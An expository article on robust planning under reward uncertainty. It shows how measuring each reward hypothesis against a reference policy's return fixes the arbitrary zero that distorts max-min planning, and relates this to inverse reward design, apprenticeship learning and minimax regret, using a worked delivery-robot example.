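# Normalizing Each Reward Hypothesis by Its Return Under a Reference Policy

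## Why a worst case over rewards needs a common zero

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize the reward it gets from a function written by a designer, who can make mistakes. One line of work in AI safety therefore has the agent treat the written reward as a clue, and plan with a set of candidate reward functions that the designer might have meant. A cautious agent can then choose the behavior whose lowest score across the set is highest. This comparison is meaningful only if the candidates' scores are on a common scale, which the usual methods of inferring rewards do not ensure. One way to provide that scale is to normalize by a reference policy, which means measuring each candidate relative to what some fixed behavior, such as the behavior seen in training or that of a human demonstrator, earns under it.

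### Policies, returns and hypotheses

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a horizon (the number of steps the agent has). A policy π maps the current step and state to an action, possibly at random. Its return J(π; r) is its expected total reward under the reward function r. Here r will usually be a reward hypothesis, a candidate for the reward function the designer had in mind.

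Much of the theory assumes that rewards are linear. A list of features φ(s) describes each state, such as whether a cell is grass or the target, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng modeled a human expert as trying to maximize a linear combination of known features. Linearity is convenient because a policy's return then depends only on the weights and the policy's feature counts, which are the expected totals of each feature along its trajectories, often with later steps discounted. If a robot spends six steps on dirt and two on grass on average, and the weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, its return is −12. The same two counts give its return under any other weights.

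An agent that is unsure of w can start with a prior probability for each weight vector and update on evidence to get a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward hypotheses. A policy then has one return for each hypothesis, so *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) treats the return as a random variable.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the reward function the designer wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the reward she really means. It assumes that she has a training environment in mind and tends to write a proxy that leads to good behavior there, as judged by the reward she really means. The proxy is then good evidence about what she wants in that environment but poor evidence about anything the environment lacked.

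In symbols, let φ_train be the feature counts of an agent that pursues the proxy in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes this proxy is proportional to exp(β w·φ_train), where β sets how competent the model takes her to be. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ_train) / Z(w)

The term Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, a weight vector that assigned high reward to all behavior would seem to explain any proxy very well. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways, by sampling proxies and by using the normalizer from an existing method that infers rewards from demonstrations.

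Their test bed is a grid world called Lavaland, where a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The robot is later placed on a map that is 5% lava. Since no behavior in training touches lava, the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Alice's proxy is therefore as compatible with weights that make lava terrible as with weights that make it harmless.

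A robot that maximizes expected reward under the posterior behaves as if the average weight vector were certain, so its uncertainty about lava does not make it careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weight vectors and had the robot choose the policy whose lowest reward across the sample is highest, which is called max-min planning. A path through lava scores very badly under at least one sampled weight vector, so the robot goes around.

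They tried two versions of this. One takes the minimum once over the whole trajectory, and the other takes it separately at every step, so that a different hypothesis can supply the worst case in each cell. The second is more pessimistic in theory, but it performed much better in an early comparison. They guessed that with a limited sample, a single weight vector seldom captures the worst case for every type of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one suitable vector per type.

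The main experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The robot that planned with the posterior did so less often than one that took the proxy literally, both when it had a direct indicator for lava and when it saw only 50-dimensional raw observations whose distribution depended on the terrain. It also performed well when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed over lava, with one indicating a target. The advantage was harder to achieve when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target before planning began. The test environments were small, and one reviewer for NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, called them "simple toy MDPs" and asked for a real problem with a reward that came from a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conceded that a robot that avoids whatever it has no evidence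 about will avoid an unexpected pot of gold too.

### What a constant does to the worst case

The difficulty with the zero appears in that paper's appendix. Suppose we add a constant c to the return of every policy under one hypothesis, r, and leave the other hypotheses alone. The hypothesis still describes the same preferences, since the difference in return between any two policies under r is unchanged. An agent that maximizes expected reward also ranks the policies as before, because if r has probability p, every policy's expected return goes up by pc.

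(The constant has to go on the return. With a fixed horizon of H steps, adding c to the reward at each step adds cH to every return, which comes to the same thing. If episodes can end early, a constant per step favors policies that linger or policies that hurry, and it does change preferences.)

Max-min planning has no such protection, because it compares a policy's scores under different hypotheses, and the constant changes only one of those scores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂, that have feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂. Shifting all features by −φ₂ makes every feature of a₂ zero, so a₂ scores 0 under every hypothesis. The score of a₁ becomes w·(φ₁ − φ₂), which is positive in the worst case only if a₁ beats a₂ under every weight vector in the sample. The agent therefore chooses a₂ if a₂ scores higher under even one of them.

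Suppose a₁ scores 5 and 2 under two hypotheses, and a₂ scores 1 and 3. The worst cases are 2 and 1, so the agent takes a₁. After the shift, a₁ scores 4 and −1 while a₂ scores 0 and 0, so the agent takes a₂. If we zeroed a₁'s features instead, a₂ would score −4 and 1, and the agent would take a₁ again. Whenever the hypotheses disagree about which action is better, the agent takes the one whose features are zero. The zero of a feature encoding is usually an accident of how someone wrote the code, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this plainly undesirable and concluded that "rewards need a reference point".

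*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the same pattern deliberately, to decide whom to treat when the data leave only an interval of possible treatment effects. It scores each treatment policy by its worst-case improvement over a baseline policy, and proves that the best unrestricted policy keeps the baseline decision for any person whose interval contains zero. This matches the two-action example, except that the action at zero is now a baseline that someone chose for a reason.

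### A running example

A delivery robot comes to a strip of terrain that was not in its training. It can take the road around, take the shortcut across, or wait. Three reward hypotheses fit the evidence. Under r1 the unknown terrain is harmless, under r2 it is harmful, and under r3 every move is penalized. The last two columns of the table show the effect of adding 30 to r3.

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Lowest | r3 + 30 | Lowest after the shift |
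|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 4 | −20 | −20 | 10 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 9 | −1 | −17 | −17 | 13 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 | 16 | 0 |

With the raw numbers, max-min planning picks waiting, whose lowest score is −14. The hypothesis that gives a policy its lowest score is the binding hypothesis. Here r3 is binding for all three policies, so the other two hypotheses don't affect the choice. Even if the shortcut earned 900 under r1, the robot would still wait.

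r3 scores the road 6 points below waiting and the shortcut 3 points below. These differences are smaller than some of those under r1 and r2. r3 controls the choice because it gives −14 even to a robot that does nothing, and that figure carries no information about what the designer wants. Adding 30 to r3 leaves waiting best under r3, the shortcut second and the road last, all by the same margins. But max-min planning now picks the road, with a worst case of 4, and r3 no longer sets the worst case for any policy. The choice switches at a constant of 20, where waiting and the road tie.

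Max-min planning can also be made to choose the shortcut. If we add a further 10 to every return under r2, the shortcut scores 9, 9 and 13, so its lowest score is 9, against 4 for the road and 0 for waiting. Each of the three policies therefore has the best worst case under some setting of the zeros. If we subtract a large enough constant from the returns under any one hypothesis, that hypothesis becomes the worst case for every policy, and max-min planning just maximizes return under it. An agent that gave the three hypotheses equal probability and maximized expected reward would take the shortcut throughout, because each constant raises all three policies' averages equally.

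### Whether anything else could fix the zero

In inverse reward design, better evidence cannot determine where each reward hypothesis has its zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features of the training environment by any constant vector φ₀ leaves their posterior unchanged. The shift multiplies both the exponential and every term of Z(w) by exp(β w·φ₀), so the factor cancels. This is good for inference, because an arbitrary encoding should not affect what the agent concludes, but it means the posterior gives the planner no information about those zeros. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied several common sources of data about rewards, including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories. They point out that many reward functions often fit equally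 well even with unlimited data.

Decision theorists met the same problem long before, with states of the world in place of reward hypotheses. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an early axiomatic study of rules for choosing without probabilities. One axiom from that tradition, called bonus invariance in TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010), requires that adding a constant to every payoff in one state should not change the choice. Max-min violates it. The lecturer did not regard this as especially serious, and there is a case for that view when payoffs are in money. A bonus paid only in a boom makes the boom a better state, so someone worried about the worst case may reasonably give more attention to the recession. But this defense requires payoffs that mean the same thing in every state, and it doesn't carry over to reward hypotheses, because adding a constant to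 one of them makes nobody better off.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, come closest to the robot's problem. They study cases where every possible payoff in one state is lower than every possible payoff in another, as r3's returns are lower than all those of r1 and r2. Max-min then depends only on the bad state. They show that max-min is no longer the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms in such cases. Another rule that satisfies them ignores the bad states whenever there are good ones and applies max-min to the rest. Under that rule, the robot would drop r3 and choose the road. So when the hypotheses' ranges do not overlap, the axioms that support caution do not establish which hypotheses the agent should be cautious about.

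Social choice theory, which combines the welfare of different people into one ranking, has precise terms for what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (is this person at least as well off as that one?) from comparisons of unit (is this person's gain twice that one's?). Adding up welfare needs only a shared unit, because adding a different constant to each person's welfare doesn't change the ranking. Max-min needs comparable levels. If each person's scale has its own zero and unit, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies when there are more than two options. It shows that one person must dictate the ranking under any rule that produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible set of welfare functions, respects unanimity, and ranks any two options by people's welfare under those two options alone.

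The theorem applies to the robot's situation, with hypotheses in place of people and policies in place of options, so some comparison between hypotheses has to come from outside them. Using a reference policy provides one by dropping the theorem's last condition. The ranking of the road against the shortcut may now depend on what a third policy, the reference, earns under each hypothesis.

Each hypothesis has an arbitrary zero, which the constants above shifted, and an arbitrary unit, since multiplying all of its returns by a positive number leaves its preferences unchanged. The proposal is to fix a single policy in advance and use its return under each hypothesis to set that hypothesis's zero and, in some versions, its unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of setting the zero, one of them based on the feature counts from training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward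 Design* (2023) includes a set of baseline features among its options for cautious planning. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* subtracts a human expert's return from the agent's under each hypothesis before evaluating the worst cases.

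## Subtracting the reference policy's return

The most direct way to use a reference policy is to make its return the zero of every hypothesis. A policy's score under a hypothesis r is then its gain over the reference, J(π; r) − J(π_ref; r), where π_ref is the reference policy. The agent looks for the policy whose smallest gain is largest:

max over π of min over r of [ J(π; r) − J(π_ref; r) ]

Some papers call this gain "baseline regret", although regret normally means a shortfall that one wants to keep small, and here higher is better.

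When rewards are linear, the bracket equals w · (μ(π) − μ(π_ref)), where μ(π) is the policy's vector of feature counts. The agent needs only μ(π_ref) from the reference policy, and it can estimate this vector from recorded trajectories without knowing why those actions were chosen. Subtracting it is the same operation that made the agent take a₂ in the two-action example, except that someone now deliberately chooses which policy has a return of zero.

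### What the subtraction removes

Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis changes the policy's return and the reference policy's return by the same amount, so the constant cancels in the gain. This holds even if each hypothesis gets a different constant. Adding 30 to r3 therefore no longer affects the delivery robot's choice.

The subtraction also removes the effect of potential-based shaping. Engineers often add bonuses to a reward function to help an agent learn faster. In potential-based shaping, a function Φ assigns a number to each state, and the agent gets a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later steps count for less. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are optimal, and that any other bonus might, unless one assumes more about the environment.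 Two hypotheses that differ only by shaping therefore have the same optimal policies and should count the same in a worst case.

To see what shaping does to a return, add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory from s₀ to s_N. Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, which Skalse and colleagues show is the negative of the average potential of the start state. This change cancels in the gain as long as the agent and the reference start from the same distribution of states. If the demonstrator's runs started from a different distribution, the gain still contains an arbitrary constant, equal to the difference between the two average starting potentials.

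Episodes that end need an extra condition because γ^N Φ(s_N) no longer vanishes and the final state depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. One gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, entering them is worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the one with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99. The solution is to set the potential to zero at the state where a trajectory ends, even if that state has a different potential in trajectories that pass through it. Shaping that breaks this rule can change the agent's preferences, and subtracting the reference policy's return won't undo that.

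The same condition explains why a constant reward per step was safe only with a fixed horizon. With γ below 1 and no end, a reward of c per step is shaping with the constant potential −c/(1 − γ). If episodes can end, the potential has to be zero at the end. The final bonus then has to be c/(1 − γ) to make up for the later steps the agent will miss, and a constant reward per step doesn't include that bonus.

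Subtracting the reference policy's return does not remove the unit of each hypothesis. If we multiply a hypothesis r by 10, all gains under r become 10 times as large. Their signs stay the same, but r may now determine the worst case when it didn't before.

### The guarantee

The reference has a gain of exactly 0 over itself under every hypothesis. So if the agent is free to choose the reference, the best smallest gain is at least 0. Let π* be the policy that achieves it, and suppose the true reward r* is one of the hypotheses. Then

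J(π*; r*) − J(π_ref; r*) ≥ min over r of [ J(π*; r) − J(π_ref; r) ] ≥ 0

and the agent does at least as well as the reference under the reward the designer meant.

The argument uses no probabilities, and the agent never has to find out which hypothesis is true. The true reward doesn't need to be on the agent's list if it is a weighted average of hypotheses on the list. Returns are linear in the reward, so a policy that does at least as well as the reference policy under every hypothesis also does so under any weighted average of them. Adding hypotheses makes the set more likely to cover the true reward, and can lower the guaranteed gain but never below 0.

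The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is bad. It also assumes that the agent knows the reference policy's return exactly, and any error in estimating that return weakens the guarantee.

Here are the delivery robot's gains with the road as the reference. The last row adds a policy, the fast road, whose raw returns are 5, 5 and −19.

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
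| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Wait | −4 | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| Fast road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the fast road, the robot takes the road. The shortcut could lose 5 if the unknown terrain is harmful, and waiting loses 4 under both r1 and r2. Hypothesis r3 determined the choice when the robot used raw returns, but it now sets the worst case for neither the shortcut nor waiting. When the fast road is available, the robot takes it, with a guaranteed gain of 1.

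Max-min planning on the raw returns would still choose to wait, because waiting scores at least −14 and the fast road can score −19. A robot that waits would do worse than one that takes the road if r1 or r2 were true, and worse than one that takes the fast road by 5.

### Apprenticeship learning as a game

The objective appears in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert and tries to do as well without knowing the reward. Abbeel and Ng had the apprentice match the expert's feature counts, and therefore the expert's return. Syed and Schapire pointed out that the apprentice then performs about as well as the expert even when the expert performs badly.

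They turned the problem into a zero-sum game. The apprentice picks a policy, and an opponent picks feature weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1. The apprentice's payoff is its gain over the expert under those weights. The opponent can do no better than to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares worst with the expert. The value of the game is therefore the largest margin by which any policy can beat the expert on every feature at once.

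Requiring nonnegative weights means assuming that more of each feature is never bad. This assumption allows the apprentice to improve on the expert. If some policy has higher counts than the expert on all features, it earns more whatever the weights are, so the value of the game is positive.

Syed and Schapire needed a slightly different proof that the value is never negative. Their apprentice draws one deterministic policy at random and sticks to it, while the expert might randomize at every step, so the expert's policy may not be one the apprentice can draw. They used von Neumann's minmax theorem, which says the value stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The apprentice then knows the weights and faces an ordinary planning problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy does at least as well as the expert's.

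Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features and finds an optimal policy for them. It then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy did badly compared with the expert, and finds an optimal policy for the new weights. After enough rounds, it mixes all the policies it has found in equal proportions. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k in the bound for Abbeel and Ng's method.

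In a simulated three-lane highway, the features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this behavior. Syed and Schapire's apprentice drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. When the expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, their apprentice matched the expert's speed but had 0.5 collisions per second instead of 1.1. This is a toy problem, and the improvement came from the feature signs that the experimenters had supplied.

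They also tried the method with no expert, by setting the expert's feature counts to zero. This reduces it to max-min planning on raw returns, with each feature's zero point set by the encoding. In this encoding, a step without a collision and a step at the lowest speed are each worth 1/2. The speed total can therefore never fall below the collision total, so driving faster than the minimum does not improve the objective. The car drove at medium speed anyway, probably because the algorithm starts from equal weights and averages over its early policies. If the lowest speed had been worth 0, speed would have been the binding feature for a slow car.

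### One linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated planning with a single optimization. Its variables x(s, a) form an occupancy measure, here the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. For hypotheses r₁ to r_k, the problem is:

maximize B, subject to

B ≤ Σ rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − J(π_ref; rᵢ), for every hypothesis i

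Σ over a of x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0

B is the guaranteed gain. The second constraint requires visits to each state to equal the probability α(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Any x that satisfies it corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. The problem is linear in x and B, so standard solvers can handle it. In a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 reward functions, the linear program took 11 seconds, compared with 1,128 seconds for the fastest version of the earlier algorithm. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* uses the same flow constraints for rewards sampled from a posterior, but averages over the worst few percent of cases instead of using the single worst one.

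But the linear program did worse when the expert was far from optimal. In one driving test, the expert drove fast and was mediocre at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. With randomly drawn weights, the average return was 8.25 for the expert, 8.84 for the linear program's policy, and 9.83 for the earlier algorithm's.

Syed and colleagues attribute this to ties. The expert was already optimal on speed, so no policy could have a positive gain on that feature, and the best guaranteed gain was 0. Every policy that matched the expert's speed and did no worse on the other features achieved that guarantee, including the expert's own. The max-min objective ranks these policies equally, even when some are much better under most weights.

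### Scoring both policies under the same hypothesis

The same form is useful when the planner is uncertain how the environment works. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) consider a company or hospital that already uses one policy and has limited data about how others would perform. They assume that the rewards are known and that the true transition probabilities lie within a known distance of their estimates. The planner maximizes the smallest gain over the current policy across the possible transition models, which take the place of reward hypotheses.

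A common alternative is to score the two policies separately and accept the new one only if its worst-case return is at least the current policy's best-case return. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a policy that is better in every case. In their example, both policies pass through the same uncertain state, which gives the current policy a return of +10 or −10. The new policy makes a better choice earlier on and earns 1 more either way, so its return is 11 or −9. The separate test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy. If we score both policies under the same model, the gain is 11 − 10 in one case and −9 − (−10) in the other, which is 1 in both.

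With reward hypotheses, the separate test would reject the fast road because its worst case is −19 and the road's best case is 4. It would even reject the road as a replacement for itself. The uncertainty that both policies share has to cancel before the minimum is taken, so the subtraction goes inside the minimum.

Their second example shows that the best policy may have to randomize. Under one model, the first of two actions gains 1 over the current policy and the second gains 0, while under the other model these gains are reversed. Either action alone has a guaranteed gain of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip has an expected gain of 1/2 under both models. Since 1/2 is not a finite multiple of 0, no constant factor bounds what a planner can lose by using only deterministic policies. The arithmetic would be the same with two reward hypotheses in place of the two models.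 The coin flip guarantees the gain only on average, so any single flip may produce no gain.

Unknown dynamics are much harder to compute with than unknown rewards. When only the reward is uncertain, a policy has a single occupancy measure and the hypotheses differ only in the rewards they attach to it, so a linear program suffices. When the dynamics are uncertain, the same policy has a different occupancy measure under every model, and errors in the transition probabilities multiply from step to step. The worst model must also make the new policy's return low and the current policy's return high with the same set of transitions. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in this setting is NP-hard, by showing that a solver for it could decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard.

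The problem becomes tractable if the planner knows exactly what happens under the current policy. That policy's return is then the same under every model, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is chosen, and ordinary worst-case planning solves the problem. Petrik and colleagues based an approximation on this by treating the transitions for the current policy's actions as error-free. They argue that this is often reasonable because the current policy usually generated the data. In a grid problem modeled on customers using a website, the approximation did significantly better than the alternatives when samples were few. A planner that trusted the estimated model could do much worse than the current policy.

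Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past behavior, call this approach relative pessimism. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with absolute pessimism, which maximizes a worst-case estimate of the return itself. They train the agent against a critic whose value estimates make the agent look as bad as possible compared with the policy that produced the data. A parameter β sets how heavily the critic is penalized for estimates that don't fit the data.

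The comparison is 0 at the data's own policy for every β. The agent therefore does no worse than that policy, whatever the β, provided that the critic's options include the correct values and the data are plentiful. Absolute pessimism can match the best results of relative pessimism with a well-chosen β, but it improves on the data's policy only for some values of β. This gives relative pessimism a practical advantage, because β is hard to tune without trying policies out.

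### When only imitation is safe

At β = 0 the critic can ignore the recorded rewards. The guarantee still holds, but Cheng and colleagues note that with a rich enough critic the agent is essentially imitating the data. The same happens when the set of reward hypotheses is too broad.

Let d = μ(π) − μ(π_ref) be the difference in feature counts. Suppose the set contains both w and −w. The gains under these hypotheses are w·d and −w·d, so the smaller one is −|w·d|, which is never positive. If the set contains such a pair for every direction, any nonzero d produces a loss under some hypothesis, so a policy can avoid a loss only by matching the reference's feature counts exactly. If the weight vectors are all those of length 1, the worst-case gain is minus the length of d, and max-min planning becomes Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

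If the hypotheses include even one reward function and its negative, no policy can have a positive worst case. Suppose the robot adds a fourth hypothesis, the negative of r1. The fast road gains 1 under r1, so it loses 1 under the negative. The road is again the only one of the four policies without a possible loss.

Syed and Schapire discuss this case when comparing their assumptions with Abbeel and Ng's. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can list it twice, once with its sign reversed. Doing this for all features forces the value of the game to 0, and the apprentice mimics the expert. They advise including both versions only for features whose sign is in doubt.

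Matching feature counts can also produce odd behavior. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* tested the 2008 linear program on a grid where the demonstrator had visited only white cells, never red ones. The resulting policy avoided the red cells, but in trying to match the demonstration's exact feature counts, it moved so randomly that it did not always finish quickly.

Whether imitation is a good outcome depends on the reference. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend relative pessimism to any reference policy when both rewards and dynamics are uncertain. Their toy example is a row of five cells with the agent in the middle. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end, but the data cover only moves to the left. The reference goes right. At least one model that fits the data has a high reward at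 the right end, so an agent that goes left risks falling far behind the reference. The agent therefore goes right too and receives the 1.0. If the reward at the right end had been 0, the data would have been the same, and so would the agent's choice. The guarantee would still have held, but the agent would have given up a known reward of 0.1 to match a reference that earned 0.

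## How the normalized worst case relates to regret

Returns under a reward hypothesis r can be measured relative to the reference policy's return or to J*(r), the best return any policy can get under r. A policy's regret is its shortfall from that best return, J*(r) − J(π; r). Minimax regret planning chooses the policy whose largest regret over all hypotheses is smallest. Adding a constant to a hypothesis doesn't change regret either, because it raises J*(r) and J(π; r) by the same amount.

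Infrastructure planners already use this rule. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of British electricity planning, where nobody knows how far homes will switch to hydrogen heating. A planner who minimizes the worst-case cost may respond mainly to the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which the choice of power stations doesn't affect. Regret removes such costs. Anderson and Zachary also simulated small problems that had two equally likely scenarios and three options, with all costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimax regret had an average cost of 0.329, against 0.343 for minimizing the worst-case cost. The advantage is small, but these random problems had no large common costs for regret to remove.

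A short identity connects regret to the gain over a reference. If we add J*(r) to the gain and subtract it again, we get

J(π; r) − J(π_ref; r) = [J*(r) − J(π_ref; r)] − [J*(r) − J(π; r)]

The gain is therefore the reference's regret minus the policy's regret, under every hypothesis. Making the smallest gain as large as possible is the same as solving

min over π of max over r of [ Regret(π; r) − Regret(π_ref; r) ]

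Optimizing the normalized worst case is minimax regret with the reference policy's regret subtracted under each hypothesis. If the reference does badly under a hypothesis, other policies can also have a lot of regret there before that hypothesis determines their worst case. If the reference is close to optimal, almost nothing is subtracted, so their regret counts nearly in full.

### When the two rules agree

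If the reference has the same regret under every hypothesis, the discount is a constant and both rules choose the same policy. Similarly, max-min planning on raw returns agrees with minimax regret when the best achievable value is the same in every state of the world, as Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. All three rules maximize the worst case of J(π; r) − c(r), where c(r) is zero for max-min planning on raw returns, J*(r) for minimax regret, and J(π_ref; r) for the normalized rule. Two of these rules agree whenever their values of c(r) differ by the same amount under every hypothesis.

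The agreement is approximate if the reference's regret varies only a little. Suppose it always lies between a and a + ε. Let V be the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, let π_R be a policy that achieves it, and let π_G be the policy with the largest smallest gain. For every hypothesis r,

Regret(π_G; r) − Regret(π_ref; r) ≤ max over r′ of [ Regret(π_R; r′) − Regret(π_ref; r′) ] ≤ V − a

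The first step holds because π_G has the smallest discounted worst case, and the second because π_R's regret is at most V while the reference's is at least a. Adding the reference's regret under r, which is at most a + ε, gives

Regret(π_G; r) ≤ V + ε

So if the reference's regret is at most ε under every hypothesis, π_G's worst regret is within ε of the minimax value. The reference also meets that bound, so the result is more useful when the reference's regret is substantial but nearly the same under every hypothesis. For example, if its regret is always between 50 and 52, π_G's worst regret is within 2 of the minimax value.

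For uncertain dynamics, Petrik and colleagues prove a related bound on how far their policy can fall short of the true optimum. The bound depends on errors in the transition estimates only for the actions that the optimal policy and the baseline take, weighted by how often those two policies visit each state.

### When the best guaranteed gain is zero

Since regret is never negative, the identity implies that a policy's gain under a hypothesis can't exceed the reference's regret under the same hypothesis. A policy's smallest gain across the hypotheses therefore can't exceed the reference's smallest regret. In the example with the fast road, the ordinary road's regrets are 5, 1 and 6, so no policy could guarantee a gain larger than the fast road's 1.

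Suppose the reference policy is optimal under at least one hypothesis in the set. Its regret under that hypothesis is 0, so no policy's smallest gain across the hypotheses can exceed 0. The reference has a gain of 0 under every hypothesis, so the max-min gain is exactly 0. If the reference is the only optimal policy under that hypothesis, every other policy has a negative gain there, so the method returns the reference.

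This can happen much more easily than having a reward function and its negative both in the set, since a single hypothesis is enough. It's a particular concern when the reference is a human demonstrator and the hypotheses are inferred from the same demonstrations. Methods for inferring rewards favor hypotheses under which the demonstrator scores well, and if one of them makes the demonstrator exactly optimal in the new environment, the agent can't guarantee any improvement. A hypothesis that gives zero reward to everything also prevents any guaranteed improvement, because all policies are optimal under it.

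With a finite set of hypotheses and randomized policies, the minmax theorem that Syed and Schapire used implies that the best guaranteed gain equals the reference's smallest regret over all weighted averages of the hypotheses. An agent can therefore guarantee an improvement if and only if no such average makes the reference optimal.

### The delivery robot's regrets

Without the fast road, the best returns under the robot's three hypotheses are 9, 4 and −14. The regrets are:

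| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Largest regret | Lowest gain over the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −5 |
| Wait | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 | −4 |

If the robot has to pick a single route, minimax regret selects the shortcut. Maximizing the worst-case gain over the road selects the road, because the road is the only optimal policy under r2 and any other choice has a negative gain there. The shortcut is likewise the only optimal policy under r1, and waiting is the only one under r3, so the method returns whichever of the three we use as the reference.

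A robot that minimizes regret can do better by choosing at random. If it takes the road with probability 0.3, takes the shortcut with probability 0.5 and waits with probability 0.2, its expected regret is 3.3 under every hypothesis. No other mixture has a lower worst-case regret, because when the hypotheses are weighted by 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40, each of the three policies has an average regret of 3.3. Every mixture then has the same average, and its worst regret can't be below that.

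Using the identity, we subtract 3.3 from the road's regrets of 5, 0 and 6 to get this mixture's gains over the road, which are 1.7, −3.3 and 2.7. The mixture has the lowest worst-case regret of any policy, but it does 3.3 worse than the road if the unknown terrain is harmful.

Suppose we use the mixture as the reference instead. Its regret is the same under all three hypotheses, so the two rules agree and return the mixture. The guaranteed gain is 0 even though the mixture isn't optimal under any single hypothesis, because it is optimal under the weighted average above.

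### Options that nobody chooses

Minimax regret is known to change its preference among existing options when a new one is added, even if the new one is never chosen. Suppose the robot can also take a detour, with returns of −20, 8 and −40. No cautious robot would take it, but it raises the best return under r2 from 4 to 8, which adds 4 to the regret of every other option under r2.

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Largest regret | Lowest gain over the road |
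|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 | −5 |
| Wait | 9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | −4 |
| Detour | 29 | 0 | 26 | 29 | −24 |

Minimax regret now selects the road instead of the shortcut. The three original policies keep the same gains over the road and the same ranking. Randomizing doesn't remove the effect. The best mixture changes to 0.78 road, 0.10 shortcut and 0.12 waiting, with a worst regret of 4.98, and the detour gets no probability.

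Economists call this effect menu dependence, where the menu is the set of available options. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the only best one in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another option that the planner won't choose. To make our robot wait, for example, we could add an option that earns 6 under r3 and −100 under the other two hypotheses. Waiting then has a worst regret of 20, compared with 23 for the shortcut, 26 for the road and 109 for the new option. Anderson and Zachary worry that a firm bidding for a public project could submit an artificial bid to make its real one win.

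The rule can also be inconsistent when it compares two options at a time. With only two routes available, the shortcut beats waiting and waiting beats the road, but the shortcut only ties with the road. Anderson and Zachary give an example of a full cycle, where each of three options loses to one of the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no preference order can represent a regret minimizer's choices, but that one can represent max-min choices. The gain over a fixed reference also gives an order, because each policy has a single score that doesn't depend on the other options.

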